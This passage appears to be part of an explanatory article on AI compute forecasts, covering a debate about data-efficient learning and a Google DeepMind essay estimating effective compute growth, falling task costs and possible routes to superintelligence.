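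In the main reply, Davidson, who built the 2023 model, argues that much more efficient learning is possible, since people learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that AI researchers working at great speed may soon discover how to achieve it. A general learning method developed in software might then need only a little real-world data to confirm that it works. Companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and by some guesses use around 20 per cent of their compute to generate more.

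Compute can produce training data for programming and mathematics, because software checks the results, but it can't produce ten years' experience of running a company. A compute forecast therefore depends on how much of its target falls into each group. Transformer notes that both sides expect new methods to be necessary and mostly disagree about whether AI would find them in months or over five to twenty years.

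#### Google DeepMind's essay

On 19 November 2026, Genewein published an essay on what might follow artificial general intelligence. It estimates that *effective* compute, which counts better algorithms as additional computation, has grown at least tenfold a year over the past decade. IT之家's *成本狂降至 100 万分之一* gives the components as about 1.5 times from computation per dollar, 3 times from algorithms and 2.5 times from spending. Together they make

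1.5 × 3 × 2.5 = 11.25

On a logarithmic scale, algorithms supply about 45 per cent of the growth counted as compute in this estimate, spending 38 per cent and hardware 17 per cent. A forecaster who projects the total forward therefore also assumes that people, or AI systems, will keep improving algorithms at the same rate.

Genewein calculates that a task needing a billion dollars of computation today might cost a thousand dollars in ten years. Only better hardware and algorithms count towards this fall, since spending more doesn't make a task cheaper. A millionfold fall in cost over ten years requires about a fourfold improvement each year, slightly less than the 4.5-fold that his rates for hardware and algorithms give together. On a more cautious estimate that allows for physical and economic limits, the number of AI agents that could run at once would grow more than a thousandfold by 2030.

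He expects that more and faster agents might be enough to get from human-level AI to some forms of superintelligence. He also describes other routes, including new kinds of learning system, cooperation among many agents, and AI that improves itself. Mediafax's *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență”* stresses that his figures extrapolate from past trends and are not firm predictions. It also reports his warning that self-improvement can stall where nobody has a reliable way to evaluate the results.
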